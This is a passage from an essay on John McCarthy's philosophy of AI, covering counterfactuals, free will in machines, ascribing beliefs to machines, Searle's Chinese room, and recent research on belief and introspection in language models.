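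Lewis had already answered the mosquito objection. In 1979 he proposed that a close world should match the actual past for as long as possible, even if that requires a small violation of natural law. The student's childhood would then stay the same, and a tiny miracle would bend his knees just before the turn. Lewis was responding to a better objection, from the philosopher Kit Fine. Suppose President Nixon had a button that would launch nuclear missiles. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he pressed it and a short circuit stopped the missiles would be much more like ours than a world after a nuclear war.

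McCarthy's method handles the Nixon example without assuming a miracle. The button and the wiring are inputs, and the war is a result. We suppose the button is pressed, leave the wiring intact and calculate that a war follows. We do not try to preserve the fact that no war took place, because it is not an input. In his 1990 draft, McCarthy described Cartesian counterfactuals as a special case of the Stalnaker-Lewis theory, with distance measured by the number of components that differ. For example, the state (2, 1, 1) is one change away from (1, 1, 1), and (2, 3, 1) is two changes away. He added that the fit is imperfect, because a state in an approximate theory may not correspond to any complete world. The method's main weakness is that it depends on someone having already chosen the right components.

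### Pearl's questions

That weakness was the main subject of an exchange with Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who works on causal reasoning. *Useful Counterfactuals* (Costello and McCarthy 1999) had developed the Cartesian account further, and Pearl sent questions to the journal's open review. He first questioned the title, arguing that every true counterfactual is useful because it carries the same kind of information as a scientific law. For example, we can use Ohm's law to work out what the voltage across a resistor would have been if the current had been different. Costello and McCarthy answered that a counterfactual is useful if believing it can affect behaviour. Nobody learns much from "If Caesar was in charge in Korea, he would have used catapults", but the policeman's sentence implies that it is unsafe to pass other cars on that hill.

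Pearl found the skiing example too involved and preferred a firing squad. The captain gives the order, the riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. If the first rifleman had not shot, the prisoner would still be dead. Pearl reached this answer in three steps, which he called abduction, action and prediction:

1. From the prisoner's death, infer that the captain gave the order.
2. Alter the mechanism that made the first rifleman obey, so that he does not shoot.
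3. Work out what follows. The others still receive the order, so the prisoner dies.

Costello and McCarthy replied that Pearl had not explained how believing this would help anyone design a better firing squad or help the victim escape. Their reply is funny but unfair, since a court trying the riflemen might care a great deal. The example is also a problem for McCarthy's own account of causes. In a paper on free will, McCarthy (2000) said that one part of a system caused a condition if changing that part's output would have prevented the condition. By this test no rifleman caused the death, because the prisoner would have died even if any one of them had held his fire. Philosophers now generally agree that simple counterfactual definitions of cause need repair.

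Pearl's most important question was what to keep fixed. Everyone accepts that other things should stay equal, he wrote, but a theory has to say which things. His own structural causal models keep mechanisms fixed, the equations by which some quantities determine others. Suppose, in McCarthy's example, that a mechanism makes y equal to 2x − 1, so that y is 1 when x is 1 and 3 when x is 2. If x is changed from 1 to 2, McCarthy's rule, applied to x, y and z, leaves y at 1 and gives u = 5. Pearl's rule keeps the equation, so y rises to 3 and u becomes f(2, 3, 1), which may not be 5. If instead y controlled x, Pearl would cut that connection before setting x to 2, and y would stay at 1. His models can therefore settle the objection that changing x might change y, provided we know whether x controls y or y controls x.

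The two approaches are closer than they look. Costello and McCarthy had proved that a counterfactual is true in one of Pearl's causal models exactly when it is true in a matching Cartesian structure, whose components are the mechanisms themselves. They agreed with Pearl that there were no major technical differences and that their theorem does not explain where the components or mechanisms come from.

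The choice of components can change the answer. For example, if the student weighs 70 kg and has 35 kg on each ski, we can ask what would have happened with 50 kg on the downhill ski. If the components are the loads on the two skis, the uphill ski still carries 35 kg, so the student would weigh 85 kg. If they are the downhill load and the total weight, the uphill ski carries only 20 kg, which is what an instructor would mean. Neither McCarthy nor Pearl gave programs a general way to work out which components to use. Pearl's version has still become the more useful tool, because it makes the modeller write down each dependence and its direction. Climate scientists use such models to attribute extreme weather to climate change, and engineers use them to make driverless vehicles safer.

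### Choice in a determined machine

McCarthy had used an operation much like Pearl's cut to explain what it means to say that an agent *can* do something. The 2000 paper revises a treatment he had published with Hayes in 1969. It represents the world as a set of connected machines that each follow fixed rules. To find out what one machine can do, we disconnect its output lines and feed in our own signals instead. The machine can bring about a condition if some sequence of these signals would do so.

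In McCarthy's example, a counter starts at 0 and adds up the signals it receives from two other machines. One of them begins by sending a 2, so the counter goes to 2 and never shows 1. But if we replace that machine's signal with a 1, the counter will show 1. The machine can therefore put the counter at 1, but it won't. The other machine cannot, because the 2 still arrives whatever it sends.

What a man can do depends on which of his outputs we imagine controlling. If we control his joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would carry him over. If we control the nerve signals to his muscles, he can no longer do that, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned. If we control only his decisions, he cannot dial the President's private number, because he does not know it. McCarthy thought each of these meanings of "can" was useful and did not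 look for a single best one. A robot needs the idea because it does not know what it will do until it has decided, so it must treat everything its outputs could achieve as possible.

This view is a form of compatibilism, on which an agent can have free will even if its choices are fully determined. McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, wrote it down in the situation calculus, his notation for actions:

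Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)) then a1 else a2

Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)), s)

An actor in situation s compares the results of actions a1 and a2 and chooses the action whose result it prefers. By the second line, it then performs that action. McCarthy's example is greedy John, who prefers more money to less. One action would leave him with $2 million and the other with $1 million, so he is bound to take the first. But he decides by using a theory in which both actions are possible and each has its own result. He first works out his options and their consequences, then picks one. In the 2006 draft, McCarthy located the feeling of freedom between these two stages, when John knows his options but the choice is not yet settled.

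On this account, free will depends on how a system works inside. A program that plays noughts and crosses by comparing possible moves has a little free will, but one that makes the same moves by looking up each position in a table has none. McCarthy doubted that frogs compare the consequences of catching different flies, and he was unsure about apes. To find out, he proposed letting an ape push a prize off a shelf to the left or right. Six baffles, each with two settings, would deflect the prize towards the ape or a rival. If the ape trained on 32 of the 64 possible arrangements and then got the other 32 right without further trial and error, it could probably foresee where the prize would go.

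In 1979 McCarthy offered a test for whether a single action is free. Suppose an agent does X because it believes "I should do X now". The action is free if the agent would not have done X had it believed "I shouldn't do X now" instead. This is a Cartesian counterfactual, in which one belief changes and the others stay the same. The test separates choices from reflexes, since a knee-jerk happens regardless of what the person believes. But by this test, a man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint also acts freely, because he would have kept it if he had believed he should. McCarthy would probably have said that the robber took away the man's good options. He remarked that East Germany denied its citizens choices, not the kind of free will that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics.

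Incompatibilists say that free will cannot exist if determinism is true. They argue that if the past and the laws of nature fix the future, then the driver's decision to pass the BMW was fixed before he was born, and he could not have done anything else. McCarthy's formulas do not refute this argument. Greedy John has two options in his own calculation but only one future, and an incompatibilist can say that this is just what an illusion of choice would look like. McCarthy did not insist on the term "free will", and allowed such readers to call it "imitation free will".

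Adding chance would not obviously help. Some other two-stage theories generate the options partly at random. According to the website Information Philosopher, Robert Kane thought such theories needed something more, because the final choice among the options is still determined. In McCarthy's version both stages are determined, so Kane's objection fully applies. The account is a good description of what a deliberating robot must do, but it does not settle whether anyone deserves blame, which McCarthy deliberately set aside.

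Philosophers have recently applied similar ideas to language models. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes three conditions for free will. The system must act on goals and beliefs, it must have alternatives to choose from, and its goals and beliefs must make the difference to what it does. List argues that we should accept that a system meets these conditions if we need to see it that way to explain its behaviour well. Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, applies this approach to agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the ability to carry out plans. Neuroscience News reports that he examines Voyager, which plays the computer game Minecraft, and "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone. He concludes that such agents have free will in this functional sense.

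McCarthy's criterion for free will is stricter than one based on behaviour alone. Two programs can make the same moves at noughts and crosses, and so invite the same explanation, even though only one has free will by his criterion. An agent that breaks a goal into steps and revises them when they fail is planning, but to satisfy McCarthy it would also have to work out the consequences of different courses of action and choose between them on that basis. Showing that it does this requires evidence about its internal workings.

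### Ethics without axioms

In the 1995 essay, McCarthy wrote that designers who want to keep a program from acting unethically "will have to build in an attitude about that". He listed ethics among the areas where no philosophical system was exact enough to program. His 1979 paper suggests what he thought was missing. A theory for judging a machine's actions would need at least one moral axiom that went beyond physical fact. Given that axiom, moral judgments could be factual. The theory would also have to define statements such as "It believed the action would harm someone", and might have to treat the machine as a member of some kind of society. He thought people probably should not make machines open to moral judgment, even once they could.

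McCarthy later said that blaming or praising people depends on human peculiarities that robots need not share. Schizophrenia, for instance, can excuse a killing, but nobody would have a reason to build it into a robot. He allowed, though, that one might praise a robot to get it to repeat what it did. Developers now do something similar when they train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers.

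They also describe in ordinary language the values they want their models to have. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a long document it calls a constitution. The version it published in January 2026 contains a few absolute prohibitions, but it mostly explains its reasons and relies on the model's judgment. It uses words like "good" and "ethical" in their everyday sense without trying to define them. OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's own rules come before the instructions of a business that builds on the model, and those come before the user's. The Model Spec also uses sample requests to show how the model should respond.

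McCarthy was right that designers would have to build in an attitude to ethics, but they did not need an exact system first. Neither document would have been any use to the kind of program he had in mind, which could draw conclusions only from sentences in logic. A language model can apply a word like "harm" without an exact definition because it has learned how people use the word. But nobody can prove what the model will do, so a developer who gives it a constitution has to test it and watch how it behaves. If McCarthy's kind of program had an axiom against harming people, its designer could have proved that it would never choose an action it believed to be harmful, though it could still have caused harm it failed to foresee.

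## Belief and mind in machines

Proving that a program would never choose an action it believed to be harmful is useful only if the program has beliefs. McCarthy thought that even very simple machines had beliefs, which led to a long argument with philosophers.

### One feature at a time

Many of McCarthy's opponents held that only a mind can have beliefs, and that a mind must have many other features. In the 1995 essay, he replied that mind has to be understood "a feature at a time". Some systems have a few beliefs but don't believe that they have them, while others may examine their own thinking at length. He had earlier refused to answer objections that began "Unless it also does X". People already talk about animals in this piecemeal way. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), McCarthy observed that someone who says "The dog wants to go out" is not claiming that the dog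 can think the sentence "I want to go out", or that it knows it is a dog.

McCarthy held that ascribing a belief or another mental quality to a machine is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful if it helps somebody understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. An ascription can be legitimate but hardly useful, as he thought it was in his best-known example, ascribing beliefs to a thermostat.

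A simple thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree colder than the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree warmer, and otherwise does nothing. McCarthy ascribed to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed to it no beliefs about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or whether it is a thermostat or has beliefs. McCarthy admitted that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat and that he chose the example partly to provoke. He compared including thermostats among things with beliefs to including 0 and 1 among the numbers. We would not bother with numbers if we only dealt with empty sets and single objects, but a number system is better for including 0 and 1.

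Ascribing beliefs can help even with a thermostat. When McCarthy's house was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. In fact, a controller had tried to shut off the hot water and failed because a valve was stuck. Describing the problem as a failed attempt rather than a false belief points to the plumbing instead of a faulty sensor.

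Ascribing beliefs to a machine is more useful when the machine is harder to understand. In the 1970s many users often shared one computer, and the system that divided up its time sometimes refused to run a person's program. One might guess that the system believed he had used up his quota or had just had his turn. McCarthy noted that a repairer could often test such guesses while knowing surprisingly little about the code. The guesses would still be useful to someone with a complete listing of the program, because the system's current state is usually hidden and a full simulation might be a billion times too slow.

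### Choosing a set of beliefs

If a program stores its beliefs as sentences, its designer can look them up. For other machines, somebody has to decide which beliefs to ascribe. McCarthy wrote B(s, p) for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. He doubted that anyone could define B once for all machines, so he gave conditions for judging a proposed B as a whole. The main ones were:

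- The beliefs include obvious consequences of one another.
- They change in a reasonable way. New beliefs come from observation, from communication or from older beliefs, and the set does not change too fast.
- They are as consistent as possible, although people and machines may both turn out to have some that conflict.
- Some of them express goals, and the machine does what it believes will achieve those goals. The more of its behaviour this explains, the better.
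- There are no more of them than the job requires.

If two sets of beliefs explain a machine's behaviour equally well, and one contains every belief in the other plus some more, then under the last condition the smaller set is better. A stone lying on the ground does nothing and does not change, so there is nothing for beliefs to explain, and the best set is the empty one. McCarthy did not use complexity as the test. He found it hard to ascribe beliefs to cars, though they are far more complicated than thermostats.

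A stone rolling downhill is a harder case than a thermostat. Someone could ascribe to it the goal of reaching the valley and the belief that the valley lies below, and it would behave accordingly. Having a complete physical explanation doesn't set the stone apart, since a bending metal strip explains many thermostats as completely as gravity explains the stone. McCarthy's remarks suggest a better way to distinguish them. Thermostats measure temperature by different mechanisms, and the three beliefs describe what they have in common. Rolling stones all work in the same way, so ascribing beliefs to them adds nothing to the physics.

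### The argument from ciphers

Several sets of beliefs might still fit the same behaviour. A man who leaves home with an umbrella may believe it will rain and want to stay dry, or believe it will be sunny and want some shade. In 2006 McCarthy complained that Quine, Putnam and Dennett seemed to assume that this kind of ambiguity always remains.

McCarthy replied with an analogy to codebreaking. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter always stands for the same other letter. The cryptogram XYZ could mean "cat" or "dog". There are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, ways to pair up the letters, and a three-letter text leaves a vast number of them possible. But most strings of letters are not English, so each further letter rules out more pairings. Once an English cryptogram is longer than about 21 letters, it usually has only one solution. McCarthy thought that a long record of a robot's interactions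 with the world would likewise have essentially one interpretation.

He called this an "empirical, scientific proposition" because logic alone does not settle it. A cryptogram of 40 letters could logically have two sensible solutions, but the statistics of English make this rare. McCarthy thought that a robot's interactions had a redundancy just as real as that of English, though much harder to measure. In 1979 he argued from everyday life that if very different sets of beliefs fitted people equally well, we would keep meeting ambiguities about our acquaintances that we could never resolve. Where several good interpretations remained, he would ascribe only the beliefs common to all of them.

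The analogy is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the possibility of a rival interpretation proves that there is one. It is a weaker guide to unfamiliar machines, because a codebreaker knows in advance that the message is in English and that the cipher is simple. If the sender may use a fresh random alphabet for each letter, 40 letters of cipher can stand for any 40-letter message, and a longer text does not narrow the possibilities. When we interpret acquaintances, we know in advance that they are much like us. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that we have no such common ground with language models, which share neither our evolution nor our cultural history. McCarthy's conditions on B would have to narrow the possible interpretations instead, and they are much looser than the rules of English spelling.

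### Searle's thermostat and the Chinese room

The best-known attack on McCarthy's view came from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle wrote that the study of mind starts from such facts as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that a theory that denies this is false. He said he was asserting this without argument. Real beliefs, he wrote, can be nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and a thermostat, a "hunk of metal on the wall", could not have beliefs of any of these kinds. He argued that if it had beliefs, so would most of the other machines in the room, and AI could never explain what distinguishes a mind from a liver.

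In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy answered that he had never credited telephones and light switches with beliefs. He held that a system has beliefs only if ascribing them is the best way to express what somebody knows about it. For example, you can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. This condition answers the charge that mind would be everywhere. But Searle also regarded such talk as metaphor. He thought we say that a door "knows" when to open because we extend our own purposes to our tools, and that this proves nothing about the door. McCarthy did not show that the explanation given to the child is more than a convenient metaphor.

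Searle mainly argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. People who are asked whether he ate the hamburger answer no, though the story doesn't say, and Schank's program could give the same answer.

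Searle imagines doing the program's work himself, in Chinese, a language he does not know. He is locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching the symbols by shape and handing others back. Unknown to him, the batches are background knowledge, a story and some questions, and the symbols he hands back are answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he does not understand a word. Since he has everything a program could give a computer, he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, because its symbols have form (syntax) but no content (semantics).

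Researchers at Berkeley objected that the man is only part of a system that includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still know no Chinese.

McCarthy replied that the man is different from the mind he is running. He called the man Mr. Hyde and the mind Dr. Jekyll, and said that Jekyll understands Chinese even though Hyde does not, provided that Jekyll meets whatever other conditions understanding requires. In 1983 he wrote instead that the set of rules understands Chinese, which is a worse version because a rule book understands nothing when nobody is following it. In 2006 he said that a person can carry out a program without having the knowledge the program has. He thought this would be obvious if people could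 run other personalities at a practical speed. He guessed that an unaided human might run the Chinese personality at a billionth of its normal speed, so a one-second reply would take more than 30 years.

Searle had expected an answer of this kind. He asked readers to suppose that the man contains one subsystem for English and another for Chinese. The English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". Searle argued that people assume the point in dispute if they insist that the Chinese subsystem must understand because its answers are good.

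Searle is right that good answers do not prove understanding. But his only evidence that Jekyll does not understand is that Hyde understands nothing, and Hyde would say the same whether or not Jekyll understood. McCarthy's reply therefore shows that the thought experiment does not prove that Jekyll lacks understanding, but it does not show that Jekyll understands. To show that, McCarthy needs his principle that we have sufficient reason to ascribe a mental quality if it accounts well enough for behaviour, and Searle rejects that principle. McCarthy did agree with Searle that a program that understands is no more a theory of understanding than a man who understands is.

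### Beliefs in language models

McCarthy expected ascription to be most useful for systems whose structure we hardly know, and language models fit that description. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state of a model a belief. The state should be accurate on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. It should be coherent, so that rewording a sentence does not change whether it is marked as true. It should be uniform, taking the same form for claims about cities as for claims about numbers. And the model should use it. Suppose researchers find the state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, and switch it to false. If the model then tells someone going out in the rain to take a newspaper, it was using that state as a belief.

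Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria of coherence and use closely match McCarthy's conditions, but their accuracy criterion does not. McCarthy asked only that the ascribed beliefs be ones we would expect the machine to have, whether true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein want accuracy because it is easy to test and because true beliefs would help explain why the models succeed. They want uniformity because they are looking for an actual state in the network. McCarthy's B(s, p) also depends on the machine's state, but no part of the machine has to stand for p.

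Their evidence also bears on the cipher argument. A probe is a small program that researchers train to read a model's internal activity, in this case to tell whether the model treats a sentence as true. One set of probes scored above 80% on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had been detecting some property that coincided with truth in the original sentences. The extra sentences exposed a false solution, as extra letters of a cryptogram would. Other false solutions will be harder to rule out. For example, a probe might detect whether a claim is both true and easy to check online, rather than whether it is true, and the sentences that researchers can safely use for testing are mostly easy to check.

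Chalmers (2025) describes a clearer case, from a board game, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play Othello and found that its internal activity encoded the state of the board. When researchers changed the activity representing a black tile on square e4 to represent a white one, the network's moves became better suited to a white tile. On McCarthy's account, a belief about e4 needs to do little more than affect the network's moves in this way.

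Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought log" of an AI system's goals and judgments. An entry might record the goal of winning a chess game, then a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win. Some philosophers object that AI cannot have beliefs because it lacks consciousness, understanding or some other quality. Chalmers suggests that researchers avoid this objection by using broader notions of belief and goal that do not require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim for 70.

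Chalmers treats machine belief much as McCarthy treated the thermostat's, but labels it more cautiously. McCarthy claimed that "belief" could mean the same for a machine as for a person. Chalmers thinks the word covers several notions, and that arguments over which one is really belief are at least partly about words. His position is easier to defend than McCarthy's and gives up little, because predicting or repairing a machine requires only the broader notion of belief.

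Language models have the most trouble meeting McCarthy's condition that beliefs should change reasonably. Herrmann and Levinstein left stability over time as an open question. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 showed a 54.7% shift in its stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and queries about safety. xAI's Grok 4 shifted 27.2% on political issues after reading texts from the opposing side. The experimenters also had the models make choices of tools designed to reveal their beliefs, and these choices shifted in the same direction. People also change their minds after long discussions, but few would change them so much so quickly.

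Language models' beliefs about plain facts are more stable. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports median stability scores of 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the definitions of words and 0.71 for what medicines treat. The scores also predicted how models responded to repeated challenges. When a model gave two claims equal probability, the challenges usually shifted its belief in the less stable claim more, a pattern that held in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. These results suit an approach that considers features of mind one at a time, because we can say that a model believes Paris is in France without saying it has a settled view on a moral dilemma, where its answer may depend on the conversation so far.

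### Machines that report on themselves

In 1995 McCarthy wrote that self-consciousness "consists in putting sentences about consciousness in memory". For example, a program might store the sentence that it does not know how to get to Boston, and then ask someone. He expected self-consciousness to come in degrees. A robot that always senses and controls the positions of its joints has a little. It has more if it has a term for itself, "I", and can reason that it has a location as other objects do, or that it can act as other agents can. At the highest level he described, it applies "believes", "wants" and "can" to itself, and has beliefs about past and possible situations, much as a typical five-year-old who finds crayons in a box can remember having thought that it held candy.

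McCarthy expected introspection to be easier for programs than for people, because a program's entire memory is open to inspection. But he thought self-simulation must be slow, because a program that could predict its own actions faster than it performed them could then do something other than what it had predicted.

Language models have not confirmed McCarthy's optimism. They talk fluently about their own thoughts, but they learned to do so from people's writing, and a model can produce the sentence "I am thinking about bread" whatever is going on inside it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore required that a model's report be accurate, that it depend on the internal state it describes, and that the model not have worked it out by reading its own earlier words.

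Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested this by planting thoughts in Claude models. Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity as it read text in capitals, then subtracted its activity on a control text to obtain a pattern for "all caps". Lindsey then added the pattern to the model's activity and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Control trials had no injection. In one injection trial, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting, before the pattern had affected any words from which it could have guessed the answer. With the best injection strength and location in the network, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. The other models that succeeded did so less often.

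*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) asked models a similar question and graded their answers strictly. A model failed if it named an unrelated concept or claimed to detect the thing itself rather than a thought about it.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's previous reply, where it made no sense. The model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for bread into the model's activity before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. It was apparently checking its earlier internal activity, which is a form of introspection, though an experimenter can deceive it.

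By McCarthy's definition, these models had some self-consciousness, but much less than he would have expected from a program that could read its own memory. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that models may invent the details they add to a correct report. The experiments do not address whether the models have any subjective experience.

In 1979 McCarthy explained awareness as belief in certain sentences. On this account, a robot that stored true sentences about damage to its arm would be aware of the damage, but the account does not address whether the robot would feel pain. Chalmers thinks the gap between computation and consciousness is much wider than the gap between computation and belief. He argues that researchers may need a scientific theory of how physical or computational states give rise to experiences before they can log a machine's experiences.
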